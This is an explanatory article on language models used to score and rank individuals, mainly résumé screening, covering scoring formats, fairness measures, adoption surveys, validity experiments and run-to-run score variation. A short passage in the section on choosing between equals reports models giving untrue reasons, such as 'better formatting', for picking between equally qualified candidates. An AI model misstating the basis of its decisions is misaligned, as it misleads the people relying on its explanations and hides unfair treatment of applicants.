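# Language models as ranking and risk-scoring tools for decisions about individuals

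## How a language model is made to score or rank people

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Their developers build them for general use, so a model that can draft letters, write software and answer tax questions can also be used to assess people. An employer can paste in a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant, a hospital can describe a patient and ask how urgent the case is, and a lender can describe a borrower and ask how likely they are to default. The answer then informs a decision about that person, sometimes without human review.

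Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. The result is called a base model. Given a résumé and a question about it, a base model might write a second question instead of answering the first. Developers then give the model further training, called post-training. Part of this is alignment training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and keep to its developer's norms, for example on honesty or discrimination. The familiar chatbots have all had alignment training.

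### From a file to a decision

Elena Marsh, an invented applicant, applies for a job as a backend software engineer, building the parts of an application that run on a server. The job requires backend experience and skills in REST APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. These requirements match an example in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an experiment on résumé screening. Marsh has three years of experience and all three skills, and she uploads her résumé as a PDF.

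Software first converts the PDF to plain text. Conversion errors carry through to the final result. If the converter scrambles a two-column layout, SQL may appear under the wrong job or disappear.

A second program then assembles the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. The prompt contains the employer's instructions ("rate this applicant's suitability from 0 to 100"), the job description and Marsh's résumé, with her name either left in or taken out.

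The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and higher settings give less probable tokens a better chance. Even at zero, answers can differ between runs, so Roy and colleagues judged each résumé 20 times at that setting.

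Next, a small program called a parser extracts the score from the model's answer. An answer of "72" is easy to parse, but "I would give this candidate 72 out of 100, given her 3 years of experience" contains three numbers, and a poorly written parser can take the wrong one. The designer also has to decide whether, when the model refuses to answer, the system should try again, pass the file to a person, or count the refusal as a rejection.

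The last step is to apply the employer's cut-off score. With a score of 72, Marsh would go on to a recruiter if the cut-off were 70, but would get a rejection email if it were 75.

Often no single company controls the whole system. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems whose résumé parser, ranking model and cut-off come from different parties. A parser can look unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking model and cut-off. Some systems add further stages. The one described in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova and Zelenchuk, 2025) also checked public data and subtracted points for risks before a human made the final decision. In a trial on 64 real applicants, it needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate,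 against 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. The trial used the recruiter's own judgement as the reference, so it doesn't show how well the chosen candidates would have done the job.

### Ways of asking for a judgement

The 0-to-100 rating is one choice among several, and each format throws away something different.

| Format | What comes back | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Shortlist" or "reject" | All differences between people on the same side of the line |
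| Rating | A number, such as 1–5 or 0–100 | Which strengths and gaps produced the number |
| Rubric | "Present", "absent" or "unclear" for each requirement | How much each requirement should count |
| Pairwise choice | The stronger of two people, or a tie | The size of the gap, and whether either person is good enough |
| Ranking | An order for a whole list | The same, for everyone on the list |
| Embedding similarity | A number for how alike two texts are | Which requirements the person meets |
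| Answer probabilities | A probability for each permitted answer | Any reasons, and any answer not on offer |

Roy and colleagues compared the first five formats. They generated 210 résumés for 14 Indian job descriptions, removing required qualifications from some and adding preferred ones to others, and ran them through four models with openly downloadable weights. When three qualifications changed, the 0-to-100 scores moved in the right direction most often, ahead of the 1-to-5 ratings and the yes-or-no answers. For the engineering job, one model, MiniMax-M3, gave the résumé with all the required skills an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without REST APIs, SQL and testing, and rose to 81.2 with three extra skills. When asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted all three versions every time, including the one missing three required skills.

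A rubric should catch that because it covers each skill separately, but the models reliably detected only added skills, not missing ones. Detection rates for removed requirements ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A rating of 60 does not mean the same thing from every model. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who switches models but keeps the old cut-off changes who gets an interview, probably without meaning to.

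Comparing people with each other avoids the need for a common scale, but a hundred applicants make 4,950 possible pairs, so a system has to sample pairs or rank people in small batches. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) includes both a rating task and a ranking task. In the ranking task, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 put three freelancers in order for one project. A comparison also produces a winner even when all the candidates are weak, and the order in which candidates appear can change who wins.

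A system can also rank people by comparing embeddings, without prompting a model with a question. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors: the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. A system can score a hundred thousand résumés this way with little computation and sort them by similarity to the job advertisement. But similar content doesn't show that an applicant is competent, and a résumé that repeats the advertisement's wording will tend to rank near the top.

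The remaining format uses the probabilities the model computes before any token is picked. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, turned American census records into short descriptions of people and added a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person earned below $50,000 (A) or above it (B). They then recorded the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token. If the model gives A 0.12 and B 0.48, with the rest spread over other tokens, the estimate for B counting only the permitted answers is 0.48 ÷ 0.60, or 80%. Cruz and colleagues found that asking the model to state a probability in words produced materially different numbers. They also found that models with and without instruction training differed in calibration, the match between stated risk and observed frequency. Instruction-trained models gave more extreme multiple-choice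 probabilities than the outcomes justified, while base models were too uncertain.

### What a conventional score has that this one lacks

Lenders scored people by computer long before language models existed. A conventional credit model is built from records of past loans, each listing facts about the borrower and whether they repaid. A statistician chooses a formula, commonly one that adds up weighted facts and converts the total to a probability. A computer then finds the weights that best fit the recorded repayments. The lender can test the resulting formula on loans it left out of the fitting.

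A general language model used without further training has not been fitted to the decision in this way. Its developer adjusted billions of weights to predict text and then to produce answers that people approve of and that follow guidelines. No one trained it on data about which engineers had done well at the firm where Marsh is applying. Her 72 is therefore a number that the model calculates as a probable continuation of a text like hers, not a 72% chance of anything. An employer with good records could train the model further on them to get something closer to a conventional score.

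Recorded outcomes can be poor measures of performance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the hiring company pymetrics, which had applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics fitted a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were labeled "do not recommend". The scores therefore measured resemblance to current staff rather than job performance, and the study had no outside measure of whether they picked good employees.

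A model's scores can be checked for validity and reliability, two concepts from psychological testing. A score is valid if it measures what it should. This includes criterion validity, meaning that the score tracks qualification or later performance, and discriminant validity, meaning that it is unaffected by what should not matter. A score is reliable if it is consistent, and test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same system judges the same file again. A model that returned 72 for every résumé would be perfectly reliable but useless. A score cannot be valid without being reliable, however, because one that jumps by 20 points between runs cannot track anything closely.

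### Three measures of fairness

"Fair" has several exact meanings, and they conflict. One requires equal selection rates, meaning that the same share of each group advances. Another requires equal error rates, meaning that the tool turns down the same share of qualified people in each group and advances the same share of unqualified people. A third requires that the decision stay the same when only the person's identity changes, so Marsh's file would get the same decision under another name.

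Take a tool that advances 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and advanced | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 4 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 52% | 31% |

The two groups have equal error rates, but their selection rates differ by 21 percentage points, a difference known as the callback gap. Lowering the cut-off for group B until 52 of its members pass, say 28 qualified and 24 unqualified, makes the selection rates equal. But the tool then wrongly advances 34% of unqualified people in group B, compared with 10% in group A.

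A better cut-off does not resolve this conflict. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in the share qualified (0.30 here) times the difference between the tool's pass rates for qualified and unqualified people (0.70 here), which gives the 0.21. The gap disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if the tool passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Somebody therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates, and Sharma and Molamohammadi want vendors to disclose which approach to fairness they took. Error rates are also harder to measure than selection rates, because they require knowing who was qualified, and an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done.

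The identity test is separate from both. If the program strips out names, swapping a name cannot alter the result, yet the tool may still advance 52 and 31. It may also respond to a proxy, a feature such as a college or neighbourhood that carries information about race or another protected characteristic. Selection rates can also be identical even when changing the name alters individual decisions. Suppose a model screens 100 files under two names each and advances 40 under each name, but five files pass only under the first name and five only under the second. Those ten pairs are discordant, meaning that matched applications received different decisions.

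American regulators compare selection rates using the impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the first example it is 31 ÷ 52, or 0.60. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact if the difference in rates is statistically significant, as it is in this example, with 100 applicants in each group. If each group had only ten applicants, and five advanced from one and three from the other, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance could easily explain the difference.

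The result depends as much on which applications are counted together as on the formula. Across all pymetrics applications, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes. When they analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the discrepancy with an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance, so the two patterns cancel when the jobs are pooled.

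### How much of this happens

The same Stanford article says that 90% of American employers screen applicants with AI. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats the figure but rightly adds "allegedly". Bommasani and colleagues, who also use the figure, took it from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% of the employers in that survey used recruitment software for the initial filtering or ranking of candidates. This is not evidence about language models, because the report came out before ChatGPT and much of the software applied fixed rules, such as excluding people with a gap in their employment.

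Official figures for the use of any kind of AI are far lower. In the US Census Bureau survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. The survey now covers 15 functions, including human resources, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). The three most common were marketing and sales, strategy, and IT. IT was third, at 41% of adopters, so at most 41% of adopters, or about 7% of all firms, used AI for human resources. However, the firms that do the most hiring are not typical.

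Surveys of people who work in hiring give higher figures. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, and that 60% of those with 5,000 or more employees used it somewhere in human resources. The report's results section lists a sample of 1,908 people, but its methods section lists 1,722. Common uses included parsing résumés and scheduling interviews, neither of which requires a score. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) studied New Jersey employers and also found modest use, which was lowest for collecting and assessing information about candidates.

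Companies that sell résumé tools report the highest figures for AI use in hiring. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that 79% of the 1,000 hiring managers Resume Genius surveyed work for companies that use AI somewhere in hiring. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use it in hiring decisions. Using AI "somewhere in hiring" can mean drafting the job advertisement. These surveys are probably a better measure of how familiar hiring managers are with AI than of how many applicants AI scores.

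Records of applicants' real outcomes exist for pymetrics, a purpose-built product that contains no language model. They cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, of which 41.8% were not recommended. For general models, the best evidence is a set of interviews with 22 American recruiters, conducted in late 2025 and reported in *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026). Fourteen used ChatGPT, and others used Gemini or Copilot, often alongside purpose-built systems such as Greenhouse or Workday. One asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of candidates, and moved those candidates to interview "almost blindly". The study sought out recruiters who already used generative AI, so it shows that general models are used to score real applicants, but not how often.

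Use in lending and health care is harder to measure. In early May 2026, 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to Census figures in Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The finance figure includes banks that use AI to draft marketing emails as well as those that use it to score borrowers. None of these surveys measures how many lenders assess applicants with a language model, or how many hospitals sort patients with one.

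## Whether the scores pick out the better candidate

### Why validity is hard to measure

An employer could test whether its scores pick out good employees by hiring a random sample of applicants, regardless of score, and comparing their scores with their job performance a year later. Hardly any employer would do this. Employers hire the people who scored well or impressed a recruiter, and they only learn how those people perform. If Elena Marsh scores 72 and the cut-off is 75, nobody finds out whether she would have been a good engineer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also distorts the evidence about the people who are hired. A score that is good for identifying unsuitable applicants can look useless when tested only on employees, because those applicants weren't hired.

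Researchers often test scores against employers' past decisions. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. A candidate counted as successful if the employer had, for example, interviewed them on site, sent them an offer or hired them. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The general-purpose models reached 0.74 to 0.77. Match Score, which the researchers' employer, Eightfold, had trained on hiring data, reached 0.85.

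The general models thus agree with employers much more than they would by chance, but employers can be wrong. If recruiters favour graduates of famous universities, a model that ranks those graduates higher will look accurate, and a model trained on the recruiters' decisions will look even more accurate. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that better predictions on a company's private records do not prove better hiring or job performance.

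Other research does not test whether the scores are valid. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers had a model rate 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in Texas but did not assess how well the ratings reflected qualifications, which they considered difficult to determine. Vendors also publish little evidence of validity. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Jane Castleman and colleagues at Princeton University, cites an earlier investigation of 18 companies selling hiring assessments, which found only one that had published validation studies.

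### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues work without outcome data by creating pairs of résumés in which one applicant is better by construction. They started with 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology companies, from the recruiting platform Greenhouse. A language model split each description into required and preferred qualifications, then wrote a base résumé that met all the requirements and none of the preferences.

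To make a weaker candidate, the model removed k randomly chosen required qualifications, where k was 1, 2 or 3. To make a stronger one, it added k preferred qualifications. For Marsh's job, the weaker version at k = 1 might lack SQL, and the stronger version might add Docker, a tool for packaging software. To make equally qualified pairs, the model reworded the base résumé without changing its qualifications, and each copy received a different sign of race and sex. The sign was either a name or something more explicit, such as an award from an association of Black professionals.

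Models may rate their own writing more highly, so the researchers used both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to generate résumés. They checked 80 of the full set of 6,809 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors.

Two axioms define the right answer. Let R(c) be the set of candidate c's attributes that matter for the job, which excludes name, race, sex and unrelated hobbies.

- Strict preference: if R(c) contains everything in R(c′) and something more, a valid screener prefers c to c′.
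- Indifference: if R(c) and R(c′) are identical, a valid screener treats the two candidates as equals.

The screener sees both résumés and either picks one or abstains, which is the correct answer for equals. Write P for its choice, S for the set of unequal pairs, E for the set of equal pairs and ⊥ for an abstention. The notation 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

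- Criterion validity = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺], the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picks the stronger candidate.
- Discriminant validity = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[P(c_A, c_B) = ⊥], the share of equal pairs in which it abstains.

Neither criterion validity nor discriminant validity means much alone. A screener that always abstains scores a perfect 1 on discriminant validity but 0 on criterion validity. One that flips a coin scores 0 on discriminant validity and 0.5 on criterion validity.

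### How the models did

The table gives results from Castleman and colleagues for nine models. In each range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude and the higher one is for résumés written by Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Criterion validity, k = 1 | Criterion validity, k = 3 | Errors that were abstentions | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
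| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 93% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 90% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 88% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 84% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 94% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 35% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 93% | 0.72 |
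| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 94% | 0.96 |

When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the best models almost always chose correctly. They did less well when the candidates differed by only one, which is probably the more common situation near the cut-off for a competitive job.

Most of the errors were abstentions. At k = 1, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the stronger candidate in 7% to 13% of pairs but picked the weaker one in only about 1%. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than a coin flip on criterion validity because it abstained so often, but it was usually right when it chose. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, seldom abstained and picked the weaker candidate in roughly a fifth of the k = 1 pairs. An abstention turns nobody away if the employer sends both files to a recruiter, which takes some time, rather than treating the abstention as a rejection.

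Criterion validity was lower with real résumés. The researchers collected ten per role from people who had posted them on Reddit, added any required qualification that was missing, and then made the same edits as before. For software engineers, average criterion validity across the nine models fell by 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.97 to 0.92, GPT-5 from 0.94 to 0.87, and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.72 to 0.43. These figures average over all three values of k. The three strongest models scored lower because they abstained more often, not because they chose the wrong candidate more often. Their correct choices and abstentions together account for all the real-résumé pairs, to two decimal places. With generated résumés, average criterion validity was 0.06 lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers.

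Some of the errors are debatable. Six of the nine models abstained when the only difference between two applicants was a sentence professing "technical curiosity and passion" for new technology, and a sceptical recruiter might have done the same. In another pair, one applicant had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counts as a mistake in the test. But the job description allowed "equivalent practical experience" in place of a degree, and the applicant who listed no education may have had that experience.

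All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Roy and colleagues, who built their résumés in the same way, tested three newer models and one from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B. Removing one required qualification lowered the average 0-to-100 score in 79% to 100% of their 14 jobs, depending on the model. Adding one preferred qualification raised it in 57% to 93%. Yes-or-no answers did far worse. Neither edit moved Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate in the right direction for any job.

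These four models also gave the requirements very different weights. For the backend engineering job, Roy and colleagues estimated that removing SQL lowered an applicant's score by 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B but only 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing automated testing, another requirement, raised the applicant's score from DeepSeek by 2 points, which violates the strict preference axiom.

### Choosing between equals

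A model that picks one of two equally qualified candidates has to base the choice on something irrelevant. Castleman and colleagues found that models gave untrue reasons for such choices, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. Models generally made more of these choices when given explicit signs of identity than when given names alone. With names alone, they wrongly picked a candidate 10% to 12% of the time for each of the four groups tested. With explicit signs, the rate was 14% for white men and 22% to 25% for Black men, Black women and white women.

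Many real systems must rank candidates and cannot abstain, so the researchers reran the equal pairs and forced the models to choose. An unbiased screener would select each group about half the time. White men had the lowest selection rates overall, and some models favoured Black and female candidates for software engineering jobs, which the researchers suggest may be an overcorrection from training against bias. The gaps were smaller or reversed for a German-speaking sales job. Larger models were not consistently less biased. Differences were negligible for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest criterion validity.

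### What the test leaves out

The axioms rank two people only when one has every qualification the other has and more, and most real choices are not like that. Marsh might have SQL and three years of experience while a rival has Docker and five years. The axioms do not rank these two, and they do not allow one qualification to count for more than another. A model could pass every test pair and still be poor at the trade-offs that make up most of a recruiter's work.

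Castleman and colleagues say that high scores on their test are necessary for validity but not sufficient. They call their measures conservative in one passage, but warn in another that results on synthetic résumés are not a lower bound on real performance. The warning is more accurate, because the scores fell a long way on real résumés.

The test also assumes that every résumé is accurate. A screener that rewards each listed skill will reward applicants who exaggerate. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 21% of the applicants who completed an AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the interview found no proficiency. An outside expert who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's skill judgements.

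### Evidence from real hiring

Aka and colleagues tested whether information from an interview conducted by a language model helps recruiters choose candidates. They ran two field experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four authors work. Applicants spent 30 to 40 minutes answering the model's questions, and recruiters received a report rating each applicant's skills. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing how each had been chosen.

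The first experiment covered four technical jobs and 1,108 applicants, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw only the résumé and a keyword-based résumé score, while others also saw the interview report. Among the 140 finalists, 29% of those chosen without the report passed the final interview, compared with 46% of those chosen with it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5.

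The second experiment made the AI interview part of a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants. Each arm produced 35 finalists, and their pass rate was 20.0 percentage points higher in the arm with the AI interview (standard error 11.8). The implied 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 1 to 34 points for the first experiment and −3 to 43 points for the second. About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview in the second experiment did not complete it, so the gain may come partly from selecting more motivated applicants.

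These experiments test an AI interview, which collects new information, rather than résumé scoring. The outcome they measure is also another human judgement, because Aka and colleagues had no data on job performance. To estimate how informative an ordinary application is, they used data on past candidates on the platform to predict who would pass the final interview from the résumé score and other conventional facts. The AUC was 0.62 for junior candidates and 0.78 for the rest. Adding the AI interview ratings raised it to 0.79 and 0.86. A language model might get more information from a résumé than a keyword score does, but a junior applicant's résumé probably doesn't contain enough for any screener to do very well.

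A much larger trial followed people into the job. According to Chicago Booth, it randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them, and humans made all the hiring decisions. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) reports that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer, with no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports increases of 18% in job starts and 17% in 30-day retention. Both figures are for all applicants, not only those hired, so the similar increases suggest that people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as other new hires. AI interviews filled more jobs with workers who were no worse, but there is little evidence that the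 workers were better.

Older research on algorithms other than language models is more favourable to machine scoring. Aka and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers sometimes overrode the result of a job test, and the people they hired in those cases left sooner than the algorithm's choices would have. They also cite Cowgill's finding that a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did. These findings suggest that a purpose-built algorithm with data on outcomes can beat human discretion, but they do not carry over to a general model that has not been given such data.

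### How well recruiters do

The usual alternative to a model's score is a recruiter's quick reading, and recruiters are not very accurate. In *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, Lerner and Bergman had 76 technical recruiters each judge about 30 engineers' résumés, with extra pay for accurate predictions. The recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. A judgment counted as correct if it matched whether the engineer had passed their first mock interview on interviewing.io, the practice platform that Lerner runs. Recruiters were right 55% of the time. Of the engineers they gave a 0% to 5% chance of passing, 47% passed, compared with 64% of those they gave a chance of 95% or more.

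Two recruiters who saw the same résumé agreed 64% of the time on whether to interview the person. Recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates overall, so two deciding independently would agree 53% of the time. That gives a kappa of about 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier, smaller study by Lerner found 0.13. FMJ's *Research Finds That Recruiters Are Not Consistent When Reviewing Resumes* reports that the résumé-tool company Kickresume found 0.49, but Kickresume asked whether a résumé matched a particular job advertisement, which may be easier to agree on than whether someone is a good engineer.

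Part of the problem is how the recruiters judged the résumés. Lerner and Bergman also trained two simple machine-learning models on past interview results, using only a few facts about each person, such as years of experience and whether they had worked at a top firm. Both models predicted the mock interview results better than the recruiters did.

Evidence on how well recruiters predict job performance is limited. *Resumes for Selection* (2025) compares recruiters' ratings with the later performance and turnover of 40 nurse applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. Its subtitle refers to "little evidence of criterion validity" for résumé assessments.

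The recruiters' 55% is not comparable with Claude Sonnet 4's 87% to 93%, because the recruiters were predicting how real people would do in an interview, while the model was looking for a deliberate edit. Roy and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They showed human experts pairs of résumés that differed by one qualification, with the edit highlighted, and the experts agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgements. For single edits, the four models' 0-to-100 scores moved in the right direction in 82% of cases on average, although averaging each score over repeated runs gave the models an advantage. Since the experts disagreed with the intended order in about a fifth of their judgements, some of what these tests count as model error may be reasonable disagreement.

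## What happens when the same file is scored again

Elena Marsh's 72 came from a single run. If the employer sent the model the same résumé, job description and instructions again, the score might be 72, 75 or 68. The variation has several causes, and setting the temperature to zero removes only one of them.

### Why the score changes

The most obvious cause of differing scores is random sampling, which happens at any temperature above zero. If "72" has a probability of 0.4 and "75" a probability of 0.3, repeated runs will return both. Many systems also have the model write an assessment before the score. Small differences can then grow, because one different word early in the assessment changes the text from which the model computes every later token.

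*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of flattery in chatbot answers, also measured how temperature affects scoring. A model scored each of 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores, which measures how widely they spread, averaged 0.07 at a temperature of zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still put the answers in roughly the right order at every temperature, but this was easy because the answers came from three widely separated levels.

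Computers make these random choices with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that fixing the seed often isn't enough to make a run repeatable, because the model, the full prompt and the numerical calculations must also be identical, and customers of a commercial service don't control all of these.

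The numerical differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Engineers commonly blamed the differences on this effect combined with the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel calculations finish. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues identified a different main cause in a post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines.

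A provider's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The arithmetic routines group their additions differently for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. Marsh's score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post quoted in Willison (2025), adds that servers without graphics chips have the same problem. The rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The post reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

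He and colleagues also wrote routines that group the additions in the same way whatever the batch size. With these, 1,000 runs of a small model gave identical output, with a slowdown of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). That paper treats the lack of exact repetition as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version, which can also repeat runs at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the seed. An employer that runs an open model on its own servers can therefore get identical output each time if it accepts slower processing.

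However, getting the same score every time does not make it more accurate. If 68 and 72 are almost equally probable, Marsh gets the same one of the two on every run, and a trivial change in the prompt might give her the other.

Providers also update their models, sometimes without telling customers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists silent updates among the reasons results fail to replicate, and advises researchers to record the model version and the date of each request. Some services let customers request a fixed, dated version, known as a pinned version. Even a pinned version can return a different score if the surrounding system changes the prompt, for example by adding search results about the applicant that change from day to day.

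Hiring experiments don't always measure how much a model's answers vary when the same file is scored again. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of how names affect résumé decisions, ran one of its models only once per request at temperature zero, so it makes no claim about that model's stability.

### Measures of repeatability

Researchers use four main measures, which can give very different impressions of the same data:

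- Exact agreement is the share of files that get the same score in both runs.
- The flip rate, for repeated runs, is the share of decisions that differ between them.
- Rank correlation measures how similarly two runs order the files. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
- Intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between files rather than differences between runs.

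In its simplest form, the ICC is:

ICC = (variance between files) ÷ (variance between files + variance between runs)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If applicants' average scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 3, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 225 ÷ (225 + 9), or 0.96. Psychologists usually call an ICC above 0.9 excellent.

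Even with an ICC of 0.96, many decisions change between runs. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the top half advance, and both the scores and the noise follow a bell curve. The share of applicants who get different decisions in two runs is then arccos(ICC) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. For an ICC of 0.96, that is about 9%, or about 90 people. For an ICC of 0.99, it is about 45 people.

Exact agreement between runs can be low even when the ICC is high. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models grade 996 students' science answers three times each. The GPT model had a single-run ICC of 0.935, but two of its runs gave the same score only 36% of the time on average. Most of the differences were small, averaging 0.24 on a 0-to-4 scale, so they would matter mainly for answers near a pass mark.

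Rank correlation does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If every applicant scores 5 points lower in the second run, the order is unchanged and the rank correlation is 1, but everyone who was less than 5 points above a fixed cut-off now fails. Such a shift lowers some versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) but does not affect others.

"Flip rate" also has more than one definition. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of runs that differ from the majority result. An applicant who passes in 90% of runs has a flip rate of 10% by that definition, but two runs picked at random will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

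### What noise does near a cut-off

Suppose Marsh would average 72 over a very large number of runs, the cut-off is 69, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Her average is one standard deviation above the cut-off, so she passes in about 84% of runs and fails in 16%. The chance that two runs give her different decisions is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%. An applicant whose long-run average is exactly at the cut-off has a 50% chance of passing each run, and two runs give different decisions half the time.

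Averaging several runs helps because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. With four runs it falls from 3 points to 1.5, which puts Marsh two standard deviations above the cut-off. The table shows how often an applicant would get different decisions if the employer carried out the whole procedure twice.

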